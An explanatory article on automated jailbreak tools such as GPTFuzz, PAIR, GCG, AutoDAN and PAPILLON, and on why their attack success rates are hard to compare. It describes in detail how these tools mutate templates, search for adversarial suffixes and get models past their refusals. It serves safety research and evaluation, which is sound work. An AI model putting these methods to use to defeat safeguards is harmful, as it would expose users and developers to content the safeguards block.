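# Automated red-teaming tools such as GPTFuzz and adaptive LLM-scored attacks: how they work and how to compare their results

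## What do automated red-teaming tools do, and what do they report?

Automated red teaming uses software to search for prompts that make a language model answer requests it should refuse. Researchers have published many such tools since 2022, and most of them summarize a run with the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of harmful test requests that the tool got the model to answer. People commonly use the ASR to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix made a system safer, or that a new attack is better than its predecessors (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

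### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teams

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the internet, and some of that text is hateful or explains how to do dangerous things. To keep such material out of the answers, developers train the model further, typically by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. One result is that the model refuses requests it classes as harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, separates defences inside the model, such as this training, from defences around it, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A chatbot user meets both at once and usually cannot tell which of them stopped a request. The *target model* of an attack therefore consists of the model itself, the developer's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), any filters, and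 the settings that control how it generates text.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer the target model would otherwise refuse. It usually has two parts, the harmful request (here called the *goal*) and the text around it. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. If the surrounding text has a slot that fits any goal, it is a *template*.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) treats the adversarial mindset as central to red teaming and distinguishes it from ordinary evaluations of trustworthiness or bias. At first people did the work by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from one such effort at Anthropic, whose stated purpose was to discover, measure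 and reduce harmful outputs. Discovering harmful outputs and measuring them have rather different requirements.

Writing jailbreak templates by hand is slow, and the templates quickly become outdated. Yu and colleagues describe one that worked on an early 2023 version of ChatGPT but failed after an update. Adding text to the beginning made it work on both versions. If small changes can make a failed template work again, it makes sense to generate them automatically.

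Using one model to test another is a slightly older idea. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a language model write half a million conversational questions, put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and ran a classifier over the replies. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, as offensive. Most of the questions were harmless small talk and there was no refusal to get around, so these failures were not jailbreaks in the later sense. Tools for getting past refusals followed in 2023, with GCG in July, GPTFuzz (Yu and colleagues) in September and PAIR in October.

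### The loop

Different as these tools look, they nearly all run the same cycle:

1. Take a goal from a test set.
2. Propose a prompt meant to get that goal answered.
3. Send the prompt to the target model and collect the response. Each such request is one *target call*.
4. Score the response, or some other signal from the target model, with a rule or a second model: the *search scorer*.
5. Keep the prompt, revise it and go round again, or stop.

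PAIR follows this procedure almost exactly. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) use an *attacker model* to write the prompts and return each failed prompt to it with the response and the score. The search ends at the first response that the scorer accepts, or at a fixed limit. In their main experiments the limit was 30 parallel conversations of three rounds each, or at most 90 target calls per goal. GPTFuzz differs mainly at the fifth step, where it adds each successful template to a pool that later rounds draw from, and continues searching until the budget of target calls runs out or another stopping rule applies.

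The limit on attempts is part of the result, because a tool that fails to reach a goal in 20 calls may reach it on the 60th. The search scorer also matters because it guides the search. If it accepts a worthless response in a tool that stops at the first success, the search for that goal ends without a real success. If it misses a real success, the tool keeps making calls. Whether these mistakes affect the published figure depends on the *final judge*, the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a success in that figure. The final judge can be the same model as the search scorer. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that reported success on the same metric their attack had optimised, so the metric was not an independent check.

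### What the attacker can see

The second step, proposing a prompt, depends on the attacker's access to the model. With *black-box* access, an attacker can only send prompts and read responses. *White-box* access includes the model's weights, which let the attacker compute internal quantities such as gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. The terms come from older research on fooling classifiers, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists them under predictive AI in its taxonomy of attacks. *LASH* (2026), a paper on combining attack strategies, points out that attackers usually lack white-box access to commercial models available only through a company's interface.

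The standard white-box tool is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It searches for a suffix, a string of tokens (word fragments) placed after the goal, that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist promising single-token swaps, computes the exact likelihood for a batch of them, and makes the swap that raises it most. The resulting suffix is often gibberish. A search that adds up the results over several goals and several models can produce one suffix that works on many of them.

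GCG cannot run on a closed model, but an attacker can search for a suffix on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a *transfer attack*, in which the tool searched on a model other than the target. In a *direct attack*, it searched on the target model itself. When Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG in direct attacks, they could report GCG results for only two of their seven target models, the two with public weights.

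Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on closed models in 2023, using 388 goals. A suffix made using the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 47.4% of goals with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. When they counted a goal as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the rates rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. The whole rise comes from the new counting rule and the extra attempts it allows.

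Transfer results are also hard to compare across papers. For GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, taking the better of two suffixes. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Chao and colleagues reported that GCG transferred from Vicuna at 57% to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. The two teams used different versions of both targets, different goals and different judges, and Chao and colleagues transferred only the prompts that had worked on Vicuna. Any of these differences could explain why the rates for the two targets are nearly equal in the first paper and 53 points apart in the second.

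Success on the source model also does not guarantee success on other models. In one GCG run, transfer to closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models, which the search was minimising, levelled off. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffix had overfitted, becoming too specialised to the source models.

### Four families

The simplest search sends the same prompt repeatedly. This can work because most chatbots generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that is refused once may be answered another time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by sending each of 50 unchanged goals 100 times to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, at an ordinary randomness setting. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every goal. A stricter judge,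 a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was, counted at least one for half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, so the 100% figure is not very reliable, but even 50% is high for an attack that only repeats the prompt.

| Family | Access needed | Where the next prompt comes from | What a run produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers that mutate templates | Black-box | A changed version of a template from the pool | Templates that fit many goals | GPTFuzz, by Yu and colleagues |
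| Attacker models guided by scores | Black-box, plus an attacker model and a search scorer | A rewrite in the light of earlier responses and scores | A readable prompt for one goal | PAIR, by Chao and colleagues |
| Gradient search | White-box on the model where the search runs; black-box is enough for transfer | Token swaps that the gradient suggests | A suffix, often unreadable, for one goal or many | GCG, by Zou and colleagues |
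| Plain resampling | Black-box, with some randomness in generation | The unchanged goal, again | A harmful response, but no new prompt | The repeated requests of Nguyen and colleagues |

These categories overlap. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) is close to plain resampling, except that it randomly changes the prompt before each attempt, and it too needs many samples to reach high success rates. *LASH* also lists methods that re-encode or restructure a request, and models trained specifically to write attacks. More recent tools search over attack strategies rather than individual prompts. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) search over whole attack programs, including the order in which a program tries things. They report an average ASR 17.0 points above the strongest rival method on target models held out from development.

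### Finding failures and measuring them

A gain of 17 points is a claim about how often attacks succeed, and much red teaming doesn't need such a claim. A developer who wants to repair a model needs examples of it going wrong, and one confirmed example is useful however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASR comparisons. The judge hardly matters either, as long as someone reads the response and agrees that it is harmful.

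*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) mostly reports individual vulnerabilities. It lists 47 validated ones in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 21 of them high severity, and a developer could work through that list without knowing any rate. But the paper also claims a measured result, that its tool discovers vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the rate of human experts for the same number of queries. This claim holds only if the humans and the tool had comparable chances and the same standard for what counts as a discovery.

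Measuring an attack takes more than one successful example because, as Nguyen and colleagues write in their opening paragraph, such an example does not establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes. A success rate also means little without knowing which questions it covers. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, half a million questions drew offensive replies from a chatbot 3.7% of the time. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke such replies, the rate rose above 40%, with the same chatbot and the same classifier. Only the questions had changed, and 78% of the new ones contained the word "invisible" because the question-writing model had settled on a single trick. The second run was arguably worse at finding varied failures, despite its higher rate.

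By early 2024, many red-teaming papers reported their results as percentages, but there was little agreement on what those percentages measured. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers and counted at least nine different evaluation setups. Few of the papers had compared the same methods.

Chouldechova and colleagues reduce the problem to a hypothetical. A research team tests its new jailbreaking method and an existing one on the same system, and the new method scores 65% while the old one scores 40%. The question is what the team can conclude from those scores.

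In these runs, the judge certainly accepted more of the new method's results, but that alone doesn't show that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial with the same numbers, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference could be due to chance. On 20 goals the scores would be 13 against 8, a gap that luck could easily produce, while on 100 goals luck becomes an unlikely explanation. But a larger sample doesn't fix the problems that concern Chouldechova and colleagues more. Nobody would accept a trial that compared survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on the other, however many patients it had. They argue that comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) often have the same flaw. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the two rates must estimate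 quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity, which depends on the choice of goals and the judge's errors.

A simple calculation shows how easily the first condition fails. Suppose the old method has a 40% chance of success on each attempt at any goal, and that attempts are independent. With two attempts per goal instead of one, its expected score is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. One extra attempt could therefore account for almost the entire gap between 65% and 40%, even if the methods were equally effective. If instead the old method always breaks the same 40% of goals and never breaks the others, a second attempt adds nothing, and the new method's lead needs another explanation. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone which case applies.

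## How does GPTFuzz search for jailbreak templates?

GPTFuzz adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or partly random inputs until one crashes it or exposes a bug. Blind random changes seldom reach the deeper parts of a program, so better fuzzers use the results of each run to guide later ones. GPTFuzz imitates one of these, AFL (American Fuzzy Lop). AFL starts with a queue of input files supplied by the user, takes one, trims it and makes many altered copies. Instrumentation inside the program records which parts of the code run for each copy. If a copy triggers a step that no earlier input did, AFL adds it to the queue as a starting point for further changes.

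Yu and colleagues replace the program with a target model and the input files with templates. They start with 77 templates, the *seeds*, taken from jailbreaks that people had shared online. They dropped jailbreaks that needed rewriting for every goal, and condensed multi-message ones into a single message. In each round, GPTFuzz selects a template from the pool, has a language model mutate it and tries the result on the target model. It keeps the new template only if the target's response counts as a jailbreak.

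This rule for keeping templates is stricter than AFL's. AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, so it can build on partial progress. GPTFuzz can't observe the target model's internals and scores each response as a success or a failure, so it discards templates that nearly worked. Its scoring is finer only when it tries each template on many goals at once, because the reward is then the share of goals for which the template worked.

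### Mutating a template

AFL's random edits suit binary files, but they would turn a paragraph of English into nonsense. Yu and colleagues have ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) do the rewriting instead, with enough randomness that the same instruction gives different results each time. GPTFuzz has five mutation operators:

- *Generate* writes a new template in a similar style, with a different story or scenario.
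- *Crossover* blends two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds new sentences at the beginning.
- *Shorten* condenses long sentences and keeps the overall meaning.
- *Rephrase* rewords every sentence, again keeping the meaning.

*Expand* only adds text at the beginning because ChatGPT couldn't reliably insert it anywhere else. Yu and colleagues graded mutations by hand from 0 to 3 for how well they followed the instruction. On a trial *insert* operator, ChatGPT averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 averaged 1.96. They still chose ChatGPT, which took 5.7 minutes for the whole test, compared with 15.3 for GPT-4. None of the operators changes the goal.

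### Choosing which template to mutate

Some templates work far better than others, so it pays to mutate the good ones more often. But a fuzzer that favours its early successes may never find out that another template had more potential. A standard compromise, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each template a score and selects the highest:

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's mean reward so far, n is the number of times GPTFuzz has selected it, N is the total number of rounds, and c is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours those that GPTFuzz has rarely tried.

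Yu and colleagues found that UCB alone still focused too much on the descendants of a few seeds. Their method, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which arranges the templates in a tree. The 77 seeds are children of a common root, and each successful mutant is a child of the template it came from. To select a template, GPTFuzz starts at the root and moves at each level to the child with the highest score. N is now the number of visits to the parent.

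Suppose the walk has reached a template with two children, with invented values throughout. The parent has 20 visits and c is 0.5. Child A has a mean reward of 0.6 from 9 visits, and child B a mean of 0.4 from 1 visit. (On the other ten visits, the walk stopped at the parent.)

- A scores 0.6 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 20 / 10), or about 0.99.
- B scores 0.4 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 20 / 2), or about 1.27.

B wins despite its lower mean, because a single visit is weak evidence.

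Ordinary tree search always continues to a leaf, a template with no children, so with it GPTFuzz could never mutate a template again once that template had produced a successful mutant. MCTS-Explore therefore stops with probability p at each template it reaches and mutates that one. It also subtracts a penalty α from the reward for each step in the path, which makes the search less likely to follow long lines of descent, but the reward is at least β for any template that succeeded on at least one goal. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, uses p = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2.

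With these settings, suppose GPTFuzz mutates B and the new template succeeds on 80 of 100 goals, which gives a reward of 0.8. The path has three entries (the root, the parent and B), so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 0.5. B's mean becomes (0.4 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.45, and the parent's mean and visit count change in the same way. B's score is now about 1.16, still higher than A's. If the new template had failed on every goal, B's mean would have dropped to 0.2 and its score to about 0.91, and the next walk would have gone to A.

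The minimum reward also hides differences between weak templates. When GPTFuzz mutates a seed, the path has two entries and the penalty is 0.2, so a new template that works on 1% of goals and one that works on 40% both get a reward of 0.2. On a resistant model, many early successes would therefore get the same reward. This seems to matter little, since Yu and colleagues got similar results with the minimum reward, β, set anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

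### Deciding what counts as a jailbreak

Yu and colleagues sort responses into four classes. In a *full refusal*, the model declines outright. In a *partial refusal*, it plays the role that the template assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In *partial compliance*, it gives the content with warnings, and in *full compliance* it gives the content without them. Both kinds of compliance count as jailbreaks. The classes don't measure whether an answer is correct or useful. For example, one answer that they call clearly jailbroken gives advice on committing a crime, but the advice is little more than to find skilled people and plan carefully.

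A fuzzer needs thousands of these judgments, so the researchers trained a small model to make them. They combined the 77 seeds with 100 goals, collected ChatGPT's 7,700 responses and labelled every one by hand. Four of the researchers spent about three days on this and voted on unclear cases, according to the 2024 version. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an open language model, on 80% of the labelled responses and tested it on the remaining 1,540. It matched the human label on 96.2% of them. Its true positive rate (the share of jailbreaks it caught) was 94.1%, and its false positive rate (the share of failed attempts it labelled as jailbreaks) was 2.7%. GPT-4 reached 92.0% accuracy on the same responses and took 87 minutes, compared with 37 seconds for RoBERTa.

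The test responses answered 20 goals that weren't in the training data, so they show that the judge can handle new goals. But all 77 templates appear in both the training and test data, and every response came from ChatGPT. In the experiments, the judge scores answers that Llama-2 and other models gave to templates created after the labelling, and its error rates there could be quite different. The same judge also scores templates during the search and evaluates the final results, so any mistake that helps a template survive the search also raises that template's reported result.

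### The 2023 experiments

Yu and colleagues first tried the 77 seeds, unchanged, on 100 goals from two public datasets. They switched off the randomness in the target models' answers and reported two main figures. *Top-1 ASR* is the best-template rate, the share of goals that the single most successful template breaks. *Top-5 ASR* takes the five most successful templates and counts a goal as broken if any of them works, which allows five attempts per goal. (Other papers use "Top-1" differently.)

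On both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, the best seed worked for 99 of the 100 goals, and the best five together covered all 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, was much more resistant. The best seed worked for 20 goals, the best five for 47, and all 77 seeds together for 54, leaving 46 for which no seed worked.

Yu and colleagues then ran two fuzzing experiments on Llama-2, each with four different sets of seeds. In the first, GPTFuzz attacked each of the 46 resistant goals separately, with up to 500 target calls per goal, and stopped at the first success. In the second, it tried every new template on all 100 goals, with 50,000 target calls in total, enough for 500 templates.

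| Starting templates | Resistant goals broken (of 46) | Mean target calls per resistant goal | Top-1 ASR, all 100 goals | Top-5 ASR, all 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds, not mutated | 0 | – | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 seeds | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had broken at least one goal | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The 5 most successful | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had broken no goal | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

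GPTFuzz used 22 calls per goal when it started from the five best seeds, but finding those seeds took 7,700 target calls, one for each combination of seed and goal. The 46 searches used about 1,000 more, for a total of about 8,700. Starting from all 77 seeds, without sorting them first, took about 8,200. Sorting therefore saved no calls on these 46 goals, though at the same rates it would have begun to save calls after about four more goals.

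The single-goal experiment also provides very little evidence about the selection method. Each run ends at its first success, so no template can receive a reward until the run is over. If GPTFuzz started afresh for each goal, as the description suggests, every mean reward stayed at zero and the pool never grew. The selection score would depend only on how often GPTFuzz had tried each seed, so the tree search would effectively take the seeds in turn. Every successful template would then have been one mutation away from human-written text, and with the five best seeds, such templates succeeded on all 46 goals.

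### "Over 90%"

Yu and colleagues claim in their abstract that GPTFuzz achieves success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, "even with suboptimal initial seed templates".

For Llama-2, "over 90%" matches the Top-5 ASR of 93% in the last row of the table, where GPTFuzz started from the 47 seeds that had broken nothing. It doesn't mean that one template works nine times out of ten, since the best single template broke 53% of the goals. In the single-goal experiment, GPTFuzz used the same seeds against the same model and succeeded on 21 of the 46 resistant goals (46%), with up to 500 calls for each.

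For ChatGPT, the claim holds even for a single template. Only three of the 77 seeds had failed on every goal, and from those three GPTFuzz produced a template that succeeded on all 100 goals. The experiment shows that mutation can turn failed templates into a successful one. But it could reveal almost nothing about whether GPTFuzz finds better templates than people do, because the best human-written seed had already succeeded on 99 goals.

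Best-template figures can also hide real improvements in a model. Yu and colleagues found that an average of 51.6 of the 77 seeds worked on each goal against the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, but only 22.4 did against the June version. The success rates of seven seeds fell by more than 90 percentage points. Yet the Top-1 ASR fell only from 100% to 99%, and the Top-5 ASR stayed at 100%. The update would barely hinder an attacker who can try every template, even though it made a randomly chosen template much less likely to work.

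The starting seeds also affect comparisons between models. Vicuna-7B was much easier to jailbreak than Llama-2, with an average of 57 of the 77 seeds working on each goal, compared with fewer than one on Llama-2. Yet GPTFuzz reached a Top-1 ASR of about 40% on Vicuna-7B and 53% on Llama-2, which would make Vicuna-7B look safer if those were the only figures reported. Vicuna-7B's score was lower because GPTFuzz started from the one seed that had broken nothing on that model, whereas it had 47 templates to start from on Llama-2.

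### Choosing the winner on the goals that score it

The score reported in the multi-goal experiment is also partly luck, because GPTFuzz tests about 500 new templates on 100 goals, picks the best, and reports that template's score on the same 100 goals.

If 500 templates each had a true success rate of 50% on harmful goals, their scores on a sample of 100 goals would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their sampling errors were independent, the best of the 500 would score about 65% on average. That score would overstate the template's true success rate by 15 points, and the template would probably score around 50% on another 100 goals. Real templates share ancestors and wording, so their errors aren't independent and the overstatement is likely smaller.

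Luck in picking the best template also raises the human-written baseline somewhat, because its 20% is the score of the best of 77 seeds on the same goals. In the imaginary example, the best of 77 would score about 62%, so picking from 500 instead adds roughly 3 points. This kind of luck therefore can't explain much of the rise from 20% to 60%.

The search may inflate the result more. GPTFuzz keeps mutating whatever works on these 100 goals, so later templates are increasingly adapted to them, whereas the people who wrote the seeds had never seen the goals. The only way to find out whether this adaptation carries over to other harmful requests is to test the finished templates on new ones.

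Yu and colleagues do this in their transfer test. They ran GPTFuzz on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, again with 100 goals, and kept a template only if it succeeded on all three models. After 80,000 target calls, they took the five best templates and tested them with another 100 goals on the original three models and nine others. The Top-5 ASR was 100% on ChatGPT, about 95% on Google's PaLM 2, about 90% on Claude 2, around 80% on Llama-2-70B (the largest Llama-2 model), and just over 60% on GPT-4 and Google's Bard. All these models date from 2023.

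The new goals weren't used to choose the five templates, so selection can't have inflated these results in the same way. The results are better evidence for claims about templates that work in general than the 60% and 87% from the multi-goal experiment. They don't show how much selection inflated those figures, because the templates came from a different search with a different rule for keeping them. The new goals also come from the same datasets as the old ones, the same judge scores the answers, and Top-5 still allows five attempts.

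GPTFuzz beat every rival method in this test, but some rivals were at a disadvantage on Top-1. Yu and colleagues chose the GPTFuzz templates by their measured success on 100 goals. For GCG, they chose the text with the lowest loss, which is an indirect sign of success, and for Masterkey, a method that has ChatGPT rewrite a human template, they picked one of five rewrites at random. The most informative comparison is with the five best human-written templates, which they also chose by measured success. Those templates came second on the commercial models, and Masterkey did about as well. Rewriting a good template without feedback therefore seems to add little, which suggests that much of GPTFuzz's advantage comes from testing many rewrites and keeping the ones that work.

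### The 2024 rerun and the ablations

In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues addressed the saturated ChatGPT baseline by picking 100 goals that none of the 77 seeds could break on either Llama-2-7B or a newer GPT-3.5, so both models started from 0%. They ran each experiment five times. With up to 500 target calls per goal, GPTFuzz broke an average of 97 goals on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama-2. A successful template cost about 5 or 6 US cents in model usage. In the multi-goal experiment, the best template broke 89% of the goals on GPT-3.5 and 58% on Llama-2, and the best five broke 93% and 85%.

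The starting point of 0% partly reflects how they picked the goals, so the final success rate matters more than the size of the rise. On GPT-3.5, one template reaches 89%, which is much stronger evidence than a move from 99% to 100%. The Llama-2 results are almost the same as in 2023 (60% and 87%), although every goal in the new set had resisted all 77 seeds. Perhaps those goals weren't especially hard, and the model had mainly learned to recognise the well-known templates. Similarly, Yu and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that the model's developers may have trained it against some of the failed seeds.

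Both versions include ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes, all using the multi-goal attack on Llama-2. In 2023, choosing seeds at random gave a Top-1 ASR of 37%, taking them in turn gave 29%, UCB gave 55%, and MCTS-Explore gave 60%. Most of the gain therefore comes from simply favouring successful templates. The 2024 version adds ordinary tree search, which reached 50%, below UCB's 54% and MCTS-Explore's 58%. Tree search seems to beat UCB only with MCTS-Explore's early stopping and changed reward. The full system's standard deviation across five runs was 3 points, so its lead over UCB is uncertain.

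The two versions of the GPTFuzz paper tested the mutation operators differently. In 2023, Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzz with one operator at a time. *Crossover* alone reached 47% and *Shorten* alone 23%, barely above the unmutated seeds, and they concluded that all five operators were necessary. In 2024, they removed one operator at a time and kept the other four, and the Top-1 ASR never fell below 51%. Removing *Expand* lowered it by 6 points, while removing *Shorten* or *Rephrase* lowered it by 2 or 3, about as much as two runs of the same system might differ. A mixture of operators clearly helps, but the evidence that all five are necessary is weak.

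### Limits

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzz depends on its human-written seeds. Even *Generate* imitates an existing template, so new templates tend to share its phrases and structure, and the search is unlikely to discover a new kind of attack. The success rate therefore measures how vulnerable a model is to variants of the 77 seeds, and a low rate doesn't show that the model is safe from other attacks.

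The goal also stays in plain words inside every prompt, so a keyword filter in front of the model could reject the request however good the template is. Yu and colleagues suggest disguising the goals as a future improvement. Their judge also misclassified some responses, often ones that people would find hard to classify too. In the 2024 version, they add that such errors could misdirect the search.

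Finally, GPTFuzz needs many target calls, and a provider may block an account that sends them too quickly. Results can differ considerably with a smaller budget. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), which presents a rival fuzzer, tested GPTFuzz with 4,000 target calls for 200 HarmBench goals. GPTFuzz succeeded on all of the goals against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28% of them against GPT-4o.

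## What did later fuzzers change?

GPTFuzz starts from well-known templates, makes many target calls and, when attacking a single goal, makes no use of templates that nearly worked. Later work addressed each of these limits. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), published a month after GPTFuzz, uses a search that builds on near misses. *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts without templates. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each attempt, and *TurboFuzzLLM* makes fewer calls with templates that aren't working.

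| Tool | What it mutates | What it keeps | Search scorer | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues | Sentences and words of a human-written jailbreak | The highest-scoring prompts, and offspring of others | Likelihood that the target model begins by agreeing | A maximum number of iterations |
| PAPILLON, by Gong and colleagues | Templates written for one goal | Templates that succeed | A RoBERTa classifier, then GPT-3.5 | 100 target calls per goal |
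| JBFuzz, by Gohil | Words in a fixed set of new seeds | No mutants, but successful seeds gain weight | A small classifier | 1,000 target calls for 100 goals |
| *TurboFuzzLLM* | Reusable templates | Templates that break at least one goal | HarmBench's classifier | 4,000 target calls for 200 goals |

### Learning from near misses

Like GCG, AutoDAN scores a prompt by how likely the target model is to begin its answer by agreeing, but it edits readable text and needs no gradients. It still needs the model's probabilities, so it can't attack a closed model that returns only text.

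AutoDAN searches with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. A language model rewrites one human-written jailbreak many times to create the first population. In each round, AutoDAN keeps the best prompts unchanged and picks parents for the rest at random, weighted by score, so a prompt that makes the agreeing answer twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent. AutoDAN then swaps sentences between parents and has the language model reword some of the results. It also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and replaces other words with high-scoring near-synonyms. The search ends when the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the iterations run out.

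A model can begin by agreeing and still say nothing harmful, so AutoDAN's results depend heavily on the final judge as well as the target. *TurboFuzzLLM* reprints HarmBench figures in which AutoDAN reached 97.5% on Zephyr 7B, an open model, but only 10.5% on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Gong and colleagues used a stricter judge than AutoDAN's own refusal list and measured 16% on Vicuna-7B and 4% on Llama-2-7B.

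Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, look for a similar signal without access to the target model's probabilities. Their tool, TriageFuzz, uses a separate open model to estimate which words in a prompt trigger refusal, and rewrites only those parts. They report an ASR of 84% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5 with a budget of 25 calls to the target model. This budget does not include the computation used to run the open model.

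This approach relies on different models refusing the same prompts. Chen and colleagues compared several models on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and found rank correlations in refusal tendency that often approached 0.90. But if half the prompts were harmful, two models that agreed only on which prompts were harmful would already have a correlation of 0.75. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the models distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is less useful to an attacker than knowing which wording of a harmful request will avoid a refusal.

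### Starting without known templates

PAPILLON attacks in two stages. In the first, it makes up to ten attempts at each goal, with a language model inventing a role or fictional setting to suit that goal. Successful templates go into a pool. In the second, it returns to the remaining goals, selects templates from the pool with GPTFuzz's MCTS-Explore method, and can add three sentences to adapt a template to the new goal.

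PAPILLON's search scorer is stricter than GPTFuzz's. A RoBERTa classifier looks for harmful content, and GPT-3.5 then rates how fully the response answers the goal, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. When Gong and colleagues used RoBERTa alone, PAPILLON's final ASR on GPT-4 fell from 80% to 40%, probably because PAPILLON, like PAIR, stops at the first response its scorer accepts.

With 100 calls to the target model per goal, PAPILLON succeeded on 80% of the goals on GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), compared with 22% for GPTFuzz. The rates were 82% and 10% on Gemini-Pro, 58% and 38% on Llama-2-7B, and 90% and 88% on GPT-3.5. According to the abstract, PAPILLON leads existing methods by more than 60% on the three commercial models, but its lead over GPTFuzz on GPT-3.5 was only 2 points.

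Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. A larger budget shouldn't lower the success rate, because a search with 150 calls can do everything that a search with 100 can. Yet when Gong and colleagues raised the budget from 50 to 150 calls in steps of 25, the ASR on Gemini-Pro was 60%, 56%, 82%, 72% and 68%. Repeated runs evidently differ by ten points or more, and the headline figure is the highest of the five. The leads over GPTFuzz on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are too large to be explained by that much noise, but the first stage's apparent benefit on GPT-4, a rise from 74% to 80%, might not be.

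### Making attempts cheaper

Gohil suspected that developers had already trained their models against the public templates, so JBFuzz starts from new stories that ChatGPT wrote around two themes that had worked in the past. It mutates a story by replacing each word with a synonym 25% of the time. In Gohil's test, this produced 389 mutants per second, compared with 0.84 when a language model wrote them. A small classifier scores responses during the search and also serves as the final judge. It receives the response but not the goal, so it can't check whether a harmful response answers the question.

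JBFuzz jailbroke eight target models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on all 100 goals, and Llama-2-7B on 91. The fuzzing may have contributed little. On Gemini 2.0, 97% of all attempts succeeded, which suggests that the new seeds worked almost as written. Gohil didn't test them unmutated; even the lowest mutation setting replaces about a quarter of the words.

The efficiency figures mostly reflect how JBFuzz chooses goals. For each attempt it draws a goal at random, apparently including goals it has already achieved, and it stops once it has achieved all 100. Even an attack that never failed would need about 519 attempts on average to draw every goal, with a standard deviation of about 126. JBFuzz needed 380 on GPT-3.5, where 89% of attempts succeeded, so its draws were somewhat lucky. Chance could also explain why one selection method took 435 attempts and purely random selection took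 624.

Gohil also reports that JBFuzz used 59 times fewer calls on GPT-3.5 than an earlier fuzzer. The success rates given for that fuzzer match those in the 2024 rerun of GPTFuzz. If the figures come from that rerun, JBFuzz may have been tested on easier goals, because the rerun used only goals on which every seed had failed.

### Dropping weak templates early

GPTFuzz tries each new template on every goal. With 200 goals and 4,000 calls, it can fully test only about 20 templates, fewer than its 77 seeds. *TurboFuzzLLM* abandons a template after a series of failures covering 10% of the goals. It also adds five mutation operators and learns which ones work best on the descendants of each seed.

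With this budget, it broke 98% of the goals on GPT-4o, compared with GPTFuzz's 28%. Both tools used the same mutator, and the same classifier guided the search and judged the results. The rate fell to 54% without the new operators and to 76% without the new selection methods. It fell to 31% without early abandonment, but that figure is hard to interpret because the tool first tries the original templates, and without early abandonment this warm-up can use much of the budget. Removing the warm-up as well raised the rate to 42%. GPTFuzz reached 69% with 20,000 calls, so its 28% reflects the small budget as much as the method.

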